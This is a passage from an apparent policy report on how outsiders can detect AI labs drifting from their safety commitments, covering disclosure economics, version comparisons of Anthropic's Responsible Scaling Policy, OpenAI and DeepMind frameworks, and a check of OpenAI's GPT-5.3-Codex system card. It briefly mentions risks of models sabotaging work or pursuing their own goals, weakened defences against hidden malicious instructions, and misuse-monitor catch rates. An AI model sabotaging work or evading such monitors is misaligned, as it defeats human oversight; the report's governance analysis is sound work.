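Ratios from several documents can be multiplied only if the documents would not share the same mistake. Two independent reports of a broken commitment would have a combined ratio of 100, which would raise the chance of drift from 30 to about 98 percent. If both assessors relied on the same faulty log, the second report would add very little evidence.

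### What silence reveals

Using the table's figures, a missing system card would be more informative than a published one. A lab that had drifted would fail to publish the card 5 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a lab that had not, so a missing card would raise the chance of drift to 52 percent. But both rates are guesses, and a small change in either would change the result considerably. If labs that had not drifted failed to publish 4 percent of the time, the chance of drift would be 35 percent.

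Two papers from 1981 make the much bolder claim that buyers will assume the worst when a seller stays silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box and can say anything true about it. If he says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the exact number, even if it is low. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them.

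The best seller discloses to stand apart from the rest, which makes the second-best seller look worse than it is, so it discloses too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. If labs behaved the same way, a lab whose testers had 28 days would publish the number, a lab with 27 days would follow, and outsiders could infer that a lab that published no number had done no testing. They could likewise assume the worst about anything else missing from a system card. Grossman concluded that the government has no need to require disclosure where it costs nothing, though he advised readers to treat this conclusion "with extreme caution".

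The argument depends on assumptions about both sellers and buyers. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight, in addition to the rule that sellers cannot lie. None of the eight fits AI labs well.

One assumption, that disclosure has no drawbacks for the lab, may not hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts intellectual property, competition and security as legitimate reasons to limit what companies reveal about training data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that disclosing details of internal monitoring could create security problems and damage a lab's reputation. When disclosure has drawbacks, only sellers above a certain quality find it worthwhile, so those who stay silent include average sellers as well as bad ones.

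The argument also assumes that the seller knows the truth, but a lab that never ran a test has no result to hide. Dranove and Jin note that a duty to publish can discourage testing, since a drug company that must disclose every finding might run fewer studies of side effects. Milgrom's version also assumes that the buyer can detect when the seller is withholding something, but outsiders often don't know which tests a lab ran, so they can't tell when a result is missing. They also don't know the range of possible results, whereas Grossman's buyer can see how many apples the box could hold.

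Buyers in these models are suspicious of silence, but real people often aren't suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player knew a fact and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others trusted silence too much, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. Readers of system cards get very little feedback, because they seldom learn what a lab left out.

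The models also assume that quality can be measured on a single scale and that all buyers value it in the same way. Readers will disagree about whether a long outside test with restricted access is better than a short one with full access. A result showing that an AI model is dangerous may worry a regulator but impress an investor.

The two remaining assumptions are that buyers will pay for every improvement and that sellers don't adjust to one another. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) provides some evidence against both. It scores 13 AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. IBM scored 95, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one. The large labs clearly did not rush to match IBM, but this is only a rough test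 of unravelling, because IBM sells mainly to businesses and the index covers much more than safety.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the data to calculate a likelihood ratio for one kind of silence, a lab's failure to explain a change to its safety framework. Zhu compared successive versions of labs' frameworks and checked whether each lab's own account of the revision would tell a reader what had changed and in which direction. The accounts failed to do so for 70 percent of weakened commitments and 52 percent of strengthened ones, a ratio of about 1.3. Weakenings made up 78 percent of the 241 changes and 82 percent of the unexplained ones, so the lack of an explanation revealed little about a change's direction. The exact figures are uncertain because language models did much of the classification and no second person classified the changes independently.

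A lab's silence about a fact is more informative when the lab certainly knows the fact, could easily disclose it, and has readers who expect it. One example is the number of days outside testers had with a model. If the lab published that number for its last three models but omits it for the fourth, readers have reason to be suspicious. An outsider can also ask for the number. Grossman's argument works best when a buyer knows which facts to request, and a lab will find it harder to explain refusing to answer "How many days did the testers have?" than leaving the number out of a long document.

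### Cheap and costly statements

Grossman contrasts a seller who states a diamond's weight with a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Anyone with a scale can check the diamond's weight, but nobody can check the doctor's claim because "best" has no definite meaning. When the important facts are hard to verify, a seller can offer a warranty instead. For example, a lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss is making a claim about her ability that will cost her money if it is wrong.

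AI labs make some statements that outsiders could disprove and others that they could not. A lab risks nothing by printing "We take safety extremely seriously", even if it is false. "Four testers from a named firm had access to the model from 3 to 31 March" is riskier, because the firm's staff, its invoices or a former employee could show that it is false. Suppose a lab that kept its promise would print the second sentence 80 percent of the time, and a lab that broke it would do so 20 percent of the time. A reader who put the chance of drift at 30 percent should lower it to about 10 percent after seeing the sentence. Statements that could be disproved can therefore provide evidence that a lab kept its promise, as well as evidence that it broke it.

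A lab's risk from making a false statement depends on its chance of being caught. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a lab puts the chance of a successful lawsuit at one in ten, the expected fine is $100,000. A lab with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than two hours. For a company that size, the threat to its reputation, contracts and staff probably matters more than the fine.

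Policy researchers call a statement or action a costly signal if the sender will pay a price for failing to make good on it. CSET distinguishes four kinds, and they are not equally useful for detecting drift:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models. Breaking it is costly only if someone notices.
- Sunk costs are priced in from the start, as with a large investment in a testing facility. The money is gone whether or not the lab goes on using the facility.
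- Installment costs fall due over time, as with continuing outside verification. They are the most useful of the four, because a lab that stops paying may leave a visible gap.
- Reducible costs are paid up front but can be recovered later, as with research into models that are easier to interpret. They may show what a lab once intended, but not whether it still keeps its promises.

A costly action may also benefit the lab. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. Withholding a product normally means giving up sales, so the warning was more believable than a blog post about danger would have been. But customers and investors also learned from it that Anthropic had built an unusually powerful model, so the net cost was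 smaller than it looked.

### Five questions for any document

An outsider will rarely have good numbers for the likelihood ratio, but answering five questions can show whether it is likely to be far from 1 and whether anyone could use the result.

1. *Is there a fixed promise to compare it with?* If a commitment is vague, no document can show a departure from it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives the example of Meta, which said it had met a commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers disagreed, but the wording left room for the dispute. "Four weeks of outside testing before release" leaves much less.

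2. *Can a reader compare it over time?* The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had also changed many of their questions, so the fall does not measure drift cleanly. A narrower comparison is more reliable. AI21 Labs published the computing power it used for training in 2024 and did not in 2025. A lab that changes its tests or its format with every model makes such comparisons difficult, even if each change is an improvement.

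3. *Could a specific statement in it prove false?* A reader should be able to name the record or witness that would contradict the statement. Dates, quantities and names usually pass. "Extensive", "robust" and "where appropriate" usually fail, because a lab can defend them whatever it did.

4. *Does the lab control whether bad news appears?* *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a range of arrangements for assessors who work inside a lab. At one end, the public never learns that the assessment took place. In a more open arrangement, the lab has a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, but the assessors decide what the report says. Secrecy may persuade more labs to let assessors in. However, if a lab can block a bad report, the absence of one tells the public almost nothing. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested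 legal protection for those who disclose risks, since without it they may have strong reasons to suppress the information.

5. *Can a reader act on it?* A report may be strong evidence and still change nothing, if it arrives after the release it concerns or never enters the routine decisions of anyone with power over the lab. The answer also depends on the reader. California's confidential summaries of internal use could be informative for a state official, but a customer will never see them.

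Without a fixed promise, a document cannot reveal drift even if it does well on the other four questions, so outsiders should not add up the answers as a score. A "no" to the second or third question, or a "yes" to the fourth, weakens the evidence but does not always make it useless. For instance, a single report can expose a breach even with no earlier report to compare it with. The fifth question is about whether the evidence will make a difference, not how strong it is.

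### Writing for the test

Labs can read these questions too, and may write documents that only seem to pass. Dranove and Jin describe a similar problem in medicine, where hospital report cards encouraged doctors to avoid the sickest patients, which improved the published figures without improving care. They also warn that a company may invest in whatever it has to disclose and cut back elsewhere. For example, a lab could give its outside testers exactly four weeks but take staff away from a danger that no document covers.

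A lab can also disclose bad results where few readers will notice them. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can absorb only a few facts, the salesman will report the most favourable ones. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes something similar. Anthropic reported that some of the new model's protections had weakened, including its defence against malicious instructions hidden in its inputs, but gave these results little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. The analysis found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and called the pattern common across leading labs. A professional reader could still find the results, which is a good reason to give the tables more weight than the summary.

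The damage this does depends on how easy it is to fake a good answer. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this the fakeability of a signal, meaning how easily a lab can send it without doing what it implies. A confident tone and an extra hundred pages are easy to fake. A dated statement that names the testers is harder to fake, because the testers would also have to stay silent. If labs respond to the third question by publishing more statements of that kind, outsiders gain even if the labs only want to look good.

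The likelihood ratio can account for this behaviour because its numerator is the chance that a drifted lab, including one that knows what readers look for, would produce the disclosure. If labs discovered that nobody contacts the named testers, those that broke the promise might print the dated sentence 70 percent of the time instead of 20. Finding the sentence would then lower the estimated chance of drift only from 30 to 27 percent. A few phone calls to testers each year could restore much of the sentence's value as evidence. Random selection also helps, because it prevents a lab from choosing only its best examples. The European Code, for example, requires randomly chosen samples of a model's inputs and outputs.

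Neither remedy works against a lab that stops running tests whose results might embarrass it. An outsider can detect this only if the lab has committed to which tests it will run and when.

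## Comparing versions of a safety framework

An outsider can compare two versions of a safety framework without inside information, because the lab publishes both, and can check whether an earlier promise is still there. The comparison can prove only that the lab changed the text, but that proof is firmer than most evidence an outsider can get. It also establishes which promises the lab's other documents have to match.

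### The procedure

An outsider begins by saving a copy of every version, with its download date, because a lab can replace the text at the same web address. The lab's announcement of each version is also worth saving, since it may describe a promise more broadly than the framework does.

The next step is to break each version into single commitments and record four things about each: who has to act, what triggers the duty, what they have to do and by when. Under the first version of Anthropic's framework, for example, each round of tests for dangerous abilities (trigger) required Anthropic (actor) to complete another round (action) within three months (deadline). Many sentences omit one or more of these. "We will continue to invest in security" has no trigger or deadline. The record should include these gaps, because a later version may fill them or create new ones.

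The outsider then looks for each commitment in the next version and classifies what happened to it:

- *Stronger*: the lab must now do something that the old text left optional.
- *Weaker*: the lab may now do something that the old text ruled out.
- *Clearer*: the new text settles a point on which reasonable readers could have disagreed.
- *Moved elsewhere*: the commitment now stands in another document, where the outsider has to find it and compare the wording again.

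In October 2024 Anthropic weakened its testing commitment by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. This doesn't by itself establish drift, since Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. A lab owes readers such an argument whenever it weakens a commitment.

A program can monitor policy pages by downloading each one at regular intervals, stripping out the layout, comparing the text with the last saved copy and sending an alert if they differ. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, runs such a tracker for AI companies, called Watchtower. Software will catch an unannounced edit to a footnote, which a human reader would probably miss, but it can't reliably judge whether the edit matters. Language models can do a first sort of the edits, as they did in Zhu's study of framework revisions, but a person should read both versions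 before accusing a lab of anything.

### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic, which calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), has the longest record to compare. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind and that 11 others have followed. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) dates each version and summarises what changed. The classifications in the last column are not Anthropic's.

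| Version | In force from | Main changes | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Testing interval rises from three months to six | Weaker on testing |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; threshold for automating AI research splits into two levels | Stronger and clearer |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
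| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Unilateral pause commitment goes; public safety goals, risk reports and some outside review arrive | Weaker on pausing, stronger on reporting |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | New definition of the AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | Mostly clearer |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of risk reports and must approve the reviewers | Stronger |
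| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; new approach to updates between risk reports | Unclear from the summary |

Anthropic says it revised the weapons threshold in version 3.3 of its safety framework "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from that explanation whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach. Anthropic does provide redlines, or marked-up copies showing the edits, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It lists none for version 3.0, the complete rewrite, so readers have to trace the largest set of changes by hand.

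Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August provides a second check because it has its own section on policy changes. That section includes headings on coverage dates and the scope of redactions. The short notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3 omit both, so a reader who relied on the notes alone could miss those changes.

With version 2.0, Anthropic also published a list of four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished a round of tests three days late. It had replaced some autonomy tests without updating the policy, although the old text could be read as requiring an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy described. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the testing interval it had missed and wrote in the new policy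 that its methods could not confidently predict the safety margin. The list shows outsiders that Anthropic fell short of some of the old rules before it relaxed them.

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework revised a footnote about the security standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the third of its tiers of safeguards. The standard was meant to prevent theft of a model's weights. The old footnote excused Anthropic from having to stop highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state, and the new one extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 protections.

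How minor the change was depends on how many employees count as sophisticated insiders. The definition is based on access to systems that process the weights, and either a handful of people or much of the technical staff might have that access. Anthropic argued that stolen weights are not the main way an amateur would get help with a weapon. But outside hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a standard that leaves out many employees may also be weaker against criminals.

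The timing suggests that Anthropic may already have been in breach of the old standard when it changed the footnote. Alternatively, it may have met the standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or it may have understood the risks better once it had a real model to protect. Comparing the two texts cannot show which explanation is correct.

### The end of the pause commitment

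According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in its early Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. The commitment was somewhat flexible, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 says that if the company could not implement the ASL-3 safeguards immediately, it would first act to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

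Version 3.0 no longer promises a unilateral pause on those terms. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the most demanding safeguards are now in the industry list. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before they finished.
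- Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. It had expected thresholds to serve as shared warning signs that would lead other companies and governments to act.
- One company might be unable to build the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have made compliance easy by defining the later safeguards loosely, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose. It also argues in the new text that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* repeats a more direct version of this argument from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who told *Time* that unilateral commitments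 made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that the old text created pressure to declare dangerous capabilities absent. If finding such a capability means the company must stop work while its rivals continue, everyone involved has a reason to read an ambiguous test as negative. He also pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

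An entry on the policy page fits his account. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold for automating AI research. It also said that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, rather than rely on those judgements alone.

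Karnofsky's argument is good, but if the old rule put pressure on Anthropic's judgement, the company's earlier findings that models were below a threshold deserve less trust. Anthropic could also have addressed that pressure by keeping the rule and letting an outside assessor decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The critics object mainly that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are racing ahead, so dropping it for that reason defeats its purpose. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode lists version 3.0 among Anthropic's failings because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and summarises his defence of the change as a need for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic's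 costly safety decisions over the past year far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* even disagreed about whether Anthropic had promised to pause if other developers did not. One side noted that an earlier description of such policies had relied mainly on government action and had discussed escape clauses. Another commenter quoted the description's statement that developers would, if needed, delay deployment or development until the safeguards were ready, and argued that it would be strange to read that as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

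Version 3.0 is drift through rewriting, whether or not a lone pause would do more harm than good, because Anthropic hasn't shown that the new rule protects as well as the old one against danger from its own models. The escape clause makes the loss smaller than some headlines implied. Under the old text, pausing was the default and Anthropic would have had to justify an exception. Now Anthropic would have to decide to pause, and if it never makes that decision, outsiders will have no record to find.

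### What came in its place

Version 3.0 improves on the old text's reporting requirements. It requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress. The policy also requires risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

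Under the previous policy, if a model crossed the lower AI research threshold, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic must still analyse this risk, but the threshold that once triggered the duty has changed. The regular risk reports now cover the risk, and the August 2026 report has a long section on it.

According to Anthropic, the lower threshold in version 2.1 was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the threshold in the later policy. A model could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI could help double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Either would require much more than the ability to do a junior researcher's job.

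Version 3.1 then made the doubling test more precise. Some readers had taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress. Anthropic said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. But progress also depends on computing power, so doubling each researcher's output would probably less than double the rate of progress. Anthropic's models would therefore probably meet the test later under its reading than under the other. A clarification can have this effect without any bad faith, so outsiders should always check which reading it adopts.

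### November 2026

Later events provide evidence in Anthropic's favour. On 10 November 2026, it said in a stock market filing that it had met the AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects as well as what it observes. If Anthropic had only wanted to avoid its own rules, it could have waited for firmer data.

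Meeting the threshold puts part of the policy into effect but does not automatically lead to a pause. Anthropic plans to keep central records of its critical AI development work, use AI to search them for threats from staff and models, and strengthen its security research and its tests of models' behaviour. According to the filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate announcement on the policy page or in the newsroom, so someone who monitored only the framework would have missed the news.

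On 30 November Amodei announced further steps in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It had also delayed full internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to release rather than training. Both report that Anthropic may extend the delay if its progress is unsatisfactory in January.

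These actions are evidence against the theory that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment because it never intended to hold back. They also had a cost, though it may have been small for shareholders, since Anthropic's share price rose by about 7 percent after the announcement. Critics wanted much more. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement.

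A voluntary pause is also harder to check than a promised one. Anthropic decides when its classifiers are good enough, and outsiders have no published standard for disputing that decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time, including a trial 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model helps build the next. If a later version of the RSP includes the waiting period and specifies who must act, what triggers the action and the deadline, outsiders will be able to hold Anthropic to it.

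### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The second version removed persuasion from its tracked categories of dangerous ability and added a clause that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

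The clause is weaker than a rule with no exception, but it requires OpenAI to announce any adjustment, which gives outsiders something to check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose) except in limited circumstances. OpenAI's list of changes did not mention this, so he could find it only by comparing the two texts.

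In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework. The competitor clause, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards but requires it to announce it, is a good place to start comparing the two versions. If the new text keeps the permission but drops the requirement, the commitment becomes weaker, and a short summary could easily leave out the change.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The February version says the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. The September version added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal use, so it is stronger in both areas.

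All three labs have therefore made some of their promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's text is the most useful to an outsider because it commits the company to saying when it uses the exception.

### Which promises does the law reach?

Comparing a framework only with its own earlier versions is no longer enough to detect drift, because labs have begun to keep separate documents to meet legal requirements. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

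SB 53 requires a large lab to follow the framework that it publishes under the statute. If that framework is the compliance document, the duty doesn't cover promises that appear only in the voluntary one. For Anthropic, this probably excludes the roadmap goals, the three-to-six-month schedule for risk reports and the trust's power to approve reviewers, unless the compliance framework repeats them. The pause announced in November is even less likely to be covered, since it appeared in an essay. The distinction between the two frameworks is not entirely clear, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that it may itself serve some regulatory requirements.

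Suppose Anthropic published a risk report four months late. California's attorney general would struggle to show that the company had failed to follow the legal framework if that framework set no deadline for the report. If the company falsely said it had kept to its schedule, and the statement concerned catastrophic risk, the state's ban on misleading statements could still apply to that statement, but not to the delay itself.

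Calvin objects that the compliance framework is weaker than the RSP and contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". SB 53 requires a lab's framework to address internal use, but a lab could try to satisfy that by describing how it assesses the risk, without promising to hold back any deployment. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended both the compliance framework and the changes to the RSP on grounds of flexibility.

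It is reasonable for a lab to keep a voluntary document separate from the legal one, because it can then set higher goals without risking a fine. But outsiders then have to compare the two documents with each other as well as with their earlier versions. A commitment that moves from the legal document to the voluntary one may lose its legal force even if its wording stays the same.

### Do readers notice changes, and do companies admit exceptions?

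*Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, showed that professional investors often fail to notice when companies change the text of their financial reports, even with money at stake. American companies file these reports every year and repeat much of the previous year's text. The paper measured how much filings from 1995 to 2014 differed from the same company's earlier report, then tracked the share prices of companies whose reports had changed a lot and those whose reports had changed little.

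The companies that had changed their reports the most did worse afterwards. An investor who bought shares in the companies with the fewest changes and bet against those with the most could have earned up to 1.88 percentage points a month more than ordinary measures of risk would explain, or over 22 percent a year. Changes to passages about lawsuits, risks and senior executives were especially informative. Yet share prices barely reacted when the altered reports came out, because too few investors had compared the text with the previous year's and noticed the bad news in it.

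AI safety frameworks are easier to monitor than company filings because there are few of them. Journalists immediately reported the end of Anthropic's pause commitment. But a footnote about insiders, or a testing rule missing from a list of changes, is easy to miss, much like a new sentence in a 100-page annual report. A public log can help by putting the old and new wording side by side, a comparison that the investors studied in *Lazy Prices* mostly failed to make.

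Logs of exceptions have a worse record. Enron's board set aside the company's code of ethics so that its finance chief could run partnerships that traded with the company. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring public companies to disclose whether they had an ethics code for senior financial officers and to promptly report any waiver of it. *Placebo Ethics* (2010), by the legal scholars Usha Rodrigues and Mike Stegemoller, found that companies hardly ever reported waivers, even when other disclosures revealed dealings with insiders that their codes appeared to prohibit.

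A company can avoid reporting a waiver by deciding that it never granted one. It can also write its code so that a transaction needs approval rather than a waiver. An AI lab has the same options. If it decides for itself what counts as an exception to its framework, an empty log is almost no evidence that it kept its promises. The log would be better evidence if outside testers, auditors or staff could add entries that the lab couldn't remove. Anthropic's policy for reporting noncompliance with the RSP lets employees raise possible violations, but the channel is internal, so outsiders don't learn what employees report.

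Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of former roadmap goals, is one of the better public logs. It keeps a goal's original wording, target date and status after the company completes or "meaningfully" modifies it. One goal from February 2026 was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all participants in the company's bug bounty combined, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October.

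Readers can check that claim in detail because the original wording survives. Anthropic's February announcement of the roadmap described a method for red-teaming "our systems" that "surpasses" the bounty participants. The goal covered only certain filters, and the method only had to match the participants. The completion notice describes a comparison with bounties on the biological weapons filters between April and September, so a careful reader would also ask for the results on chemical weapons. None of this shows that Anthropic missed its goal, but it shows that an announcement can make a commitment sound much stronger than it is.

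The archive has two weaknesses as a test of drift. Anthropic assesses its own progress and decides which modifications are meaningful enough to record there. Some goals are also easy to meet. In April 2026, the company marked as met a goal to launch ambitious security research projects, which it could achieve by starting them, and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October roadmap promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, which will be the next dated test.

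### When the text stays the same

A lab can drift from its safety commitments without changing the text of its framework. In a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the company and its critics interpreted the same sentence of the framework differently, so comparing versions would not have revealed the disagreement.

Comparing versions also cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the AI research threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR could take part in this debate because Anthropic had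 given it nonpublic data that does not appear in the policy.

Comparing versions of a framework won't reveal staff cuts, skipped tests or heavier use of models inside the lab, because none of these changes the text. An outsider who has saved every version can tell which rule applied on the day a lab released a model, but has to check the model's system card to see whether the lab followed it.

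## Checking a system card against the framework

The system card is the first place to look for a breach because the lab uses it to describe what it did before releasing a model. An outsider who knows which version of the framework applied can check the card against each promise and record which ones the lab kept.

### The procedure

The outsider lists every commitment the model triggered under the framework in force on the day of release, quoting the framework word for word. The exact wording matters because the lab may restate a commitment in the system card in a way that requires less.

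The outsider then finds the passage in the card that answers each item and gives the item a mark:

- *Met*: the card contains specific evidence that the lab did what it promised.
- *Unmet*: the lab's own account shows that it did not.
- *Not shown*: the card doesn't settle the matter.

A lab may have kept a promise marked "not shown" without publishing the proof, and some details would help attackers, so the mark is not an accusation. The outsider can use it to ask the lab a precise question. If the lab argues that a promise didn't apply to this model, the outsider should look for evidence of that too, because a lab can escape a duty by deciding that nothing triggered it.

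### GPT-5.3-Codex, item by item

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code with little supervision. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, was in force at the time. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold for cyberattacks if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

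OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It tested the model on professional-level hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications to exploit, and simulated networks to attack, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's threshold on all three. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards associated with High despite its uncertainty, so an outsider can put all of them on the list.

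| What the framework requires | What OpenAI reported in the card | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls that meet the High standard | A short general description of access limits, monitoring and security teams | Not shown |
| Safeguards against misuse by customers | Refusal training, a two-stage monitor, action against suspicious accounts, identity checks | Met |
| Proof that those safeguards reduce the risk enough | Test results, some of them poor, and the company's judgement that the remaining risk is small enough | Not shown |
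| Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Monitoring that OpenAI itself called inadequate for this purpose | Unmet, unless the duty also depends on autonomy |
| Contributions to cyberdefence | A free security tool for some open-source projects and an access programme for defenders | Met |
| Publication of the tests, their results and the reasons for release | Results for all three dangers, with reasons | Met |

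The security row is marked "not shown" because OpenAI didn't go through the specific practices listed in the framework, such as outside audits and approval by several people for changes to critical systems. One sentence in the card refers to the weights behind ChatGPT agent, an older product, so OpenAI probably copied that sentence from an earlier card.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the misuse safeguards are good enough. The framework requires OpenAI to set a pass mark for each safeguard. The card includes one for the first stage of the monitor, which had to catch at least 90 percent of content about cybersecurity. For the second stage, which decides whether that content is dangerous, OpenAI reported results without a pass mark. This stage caught 78 percent of the dangerous requests and 89 percent of the dangerous answers on deliberately hard examples.

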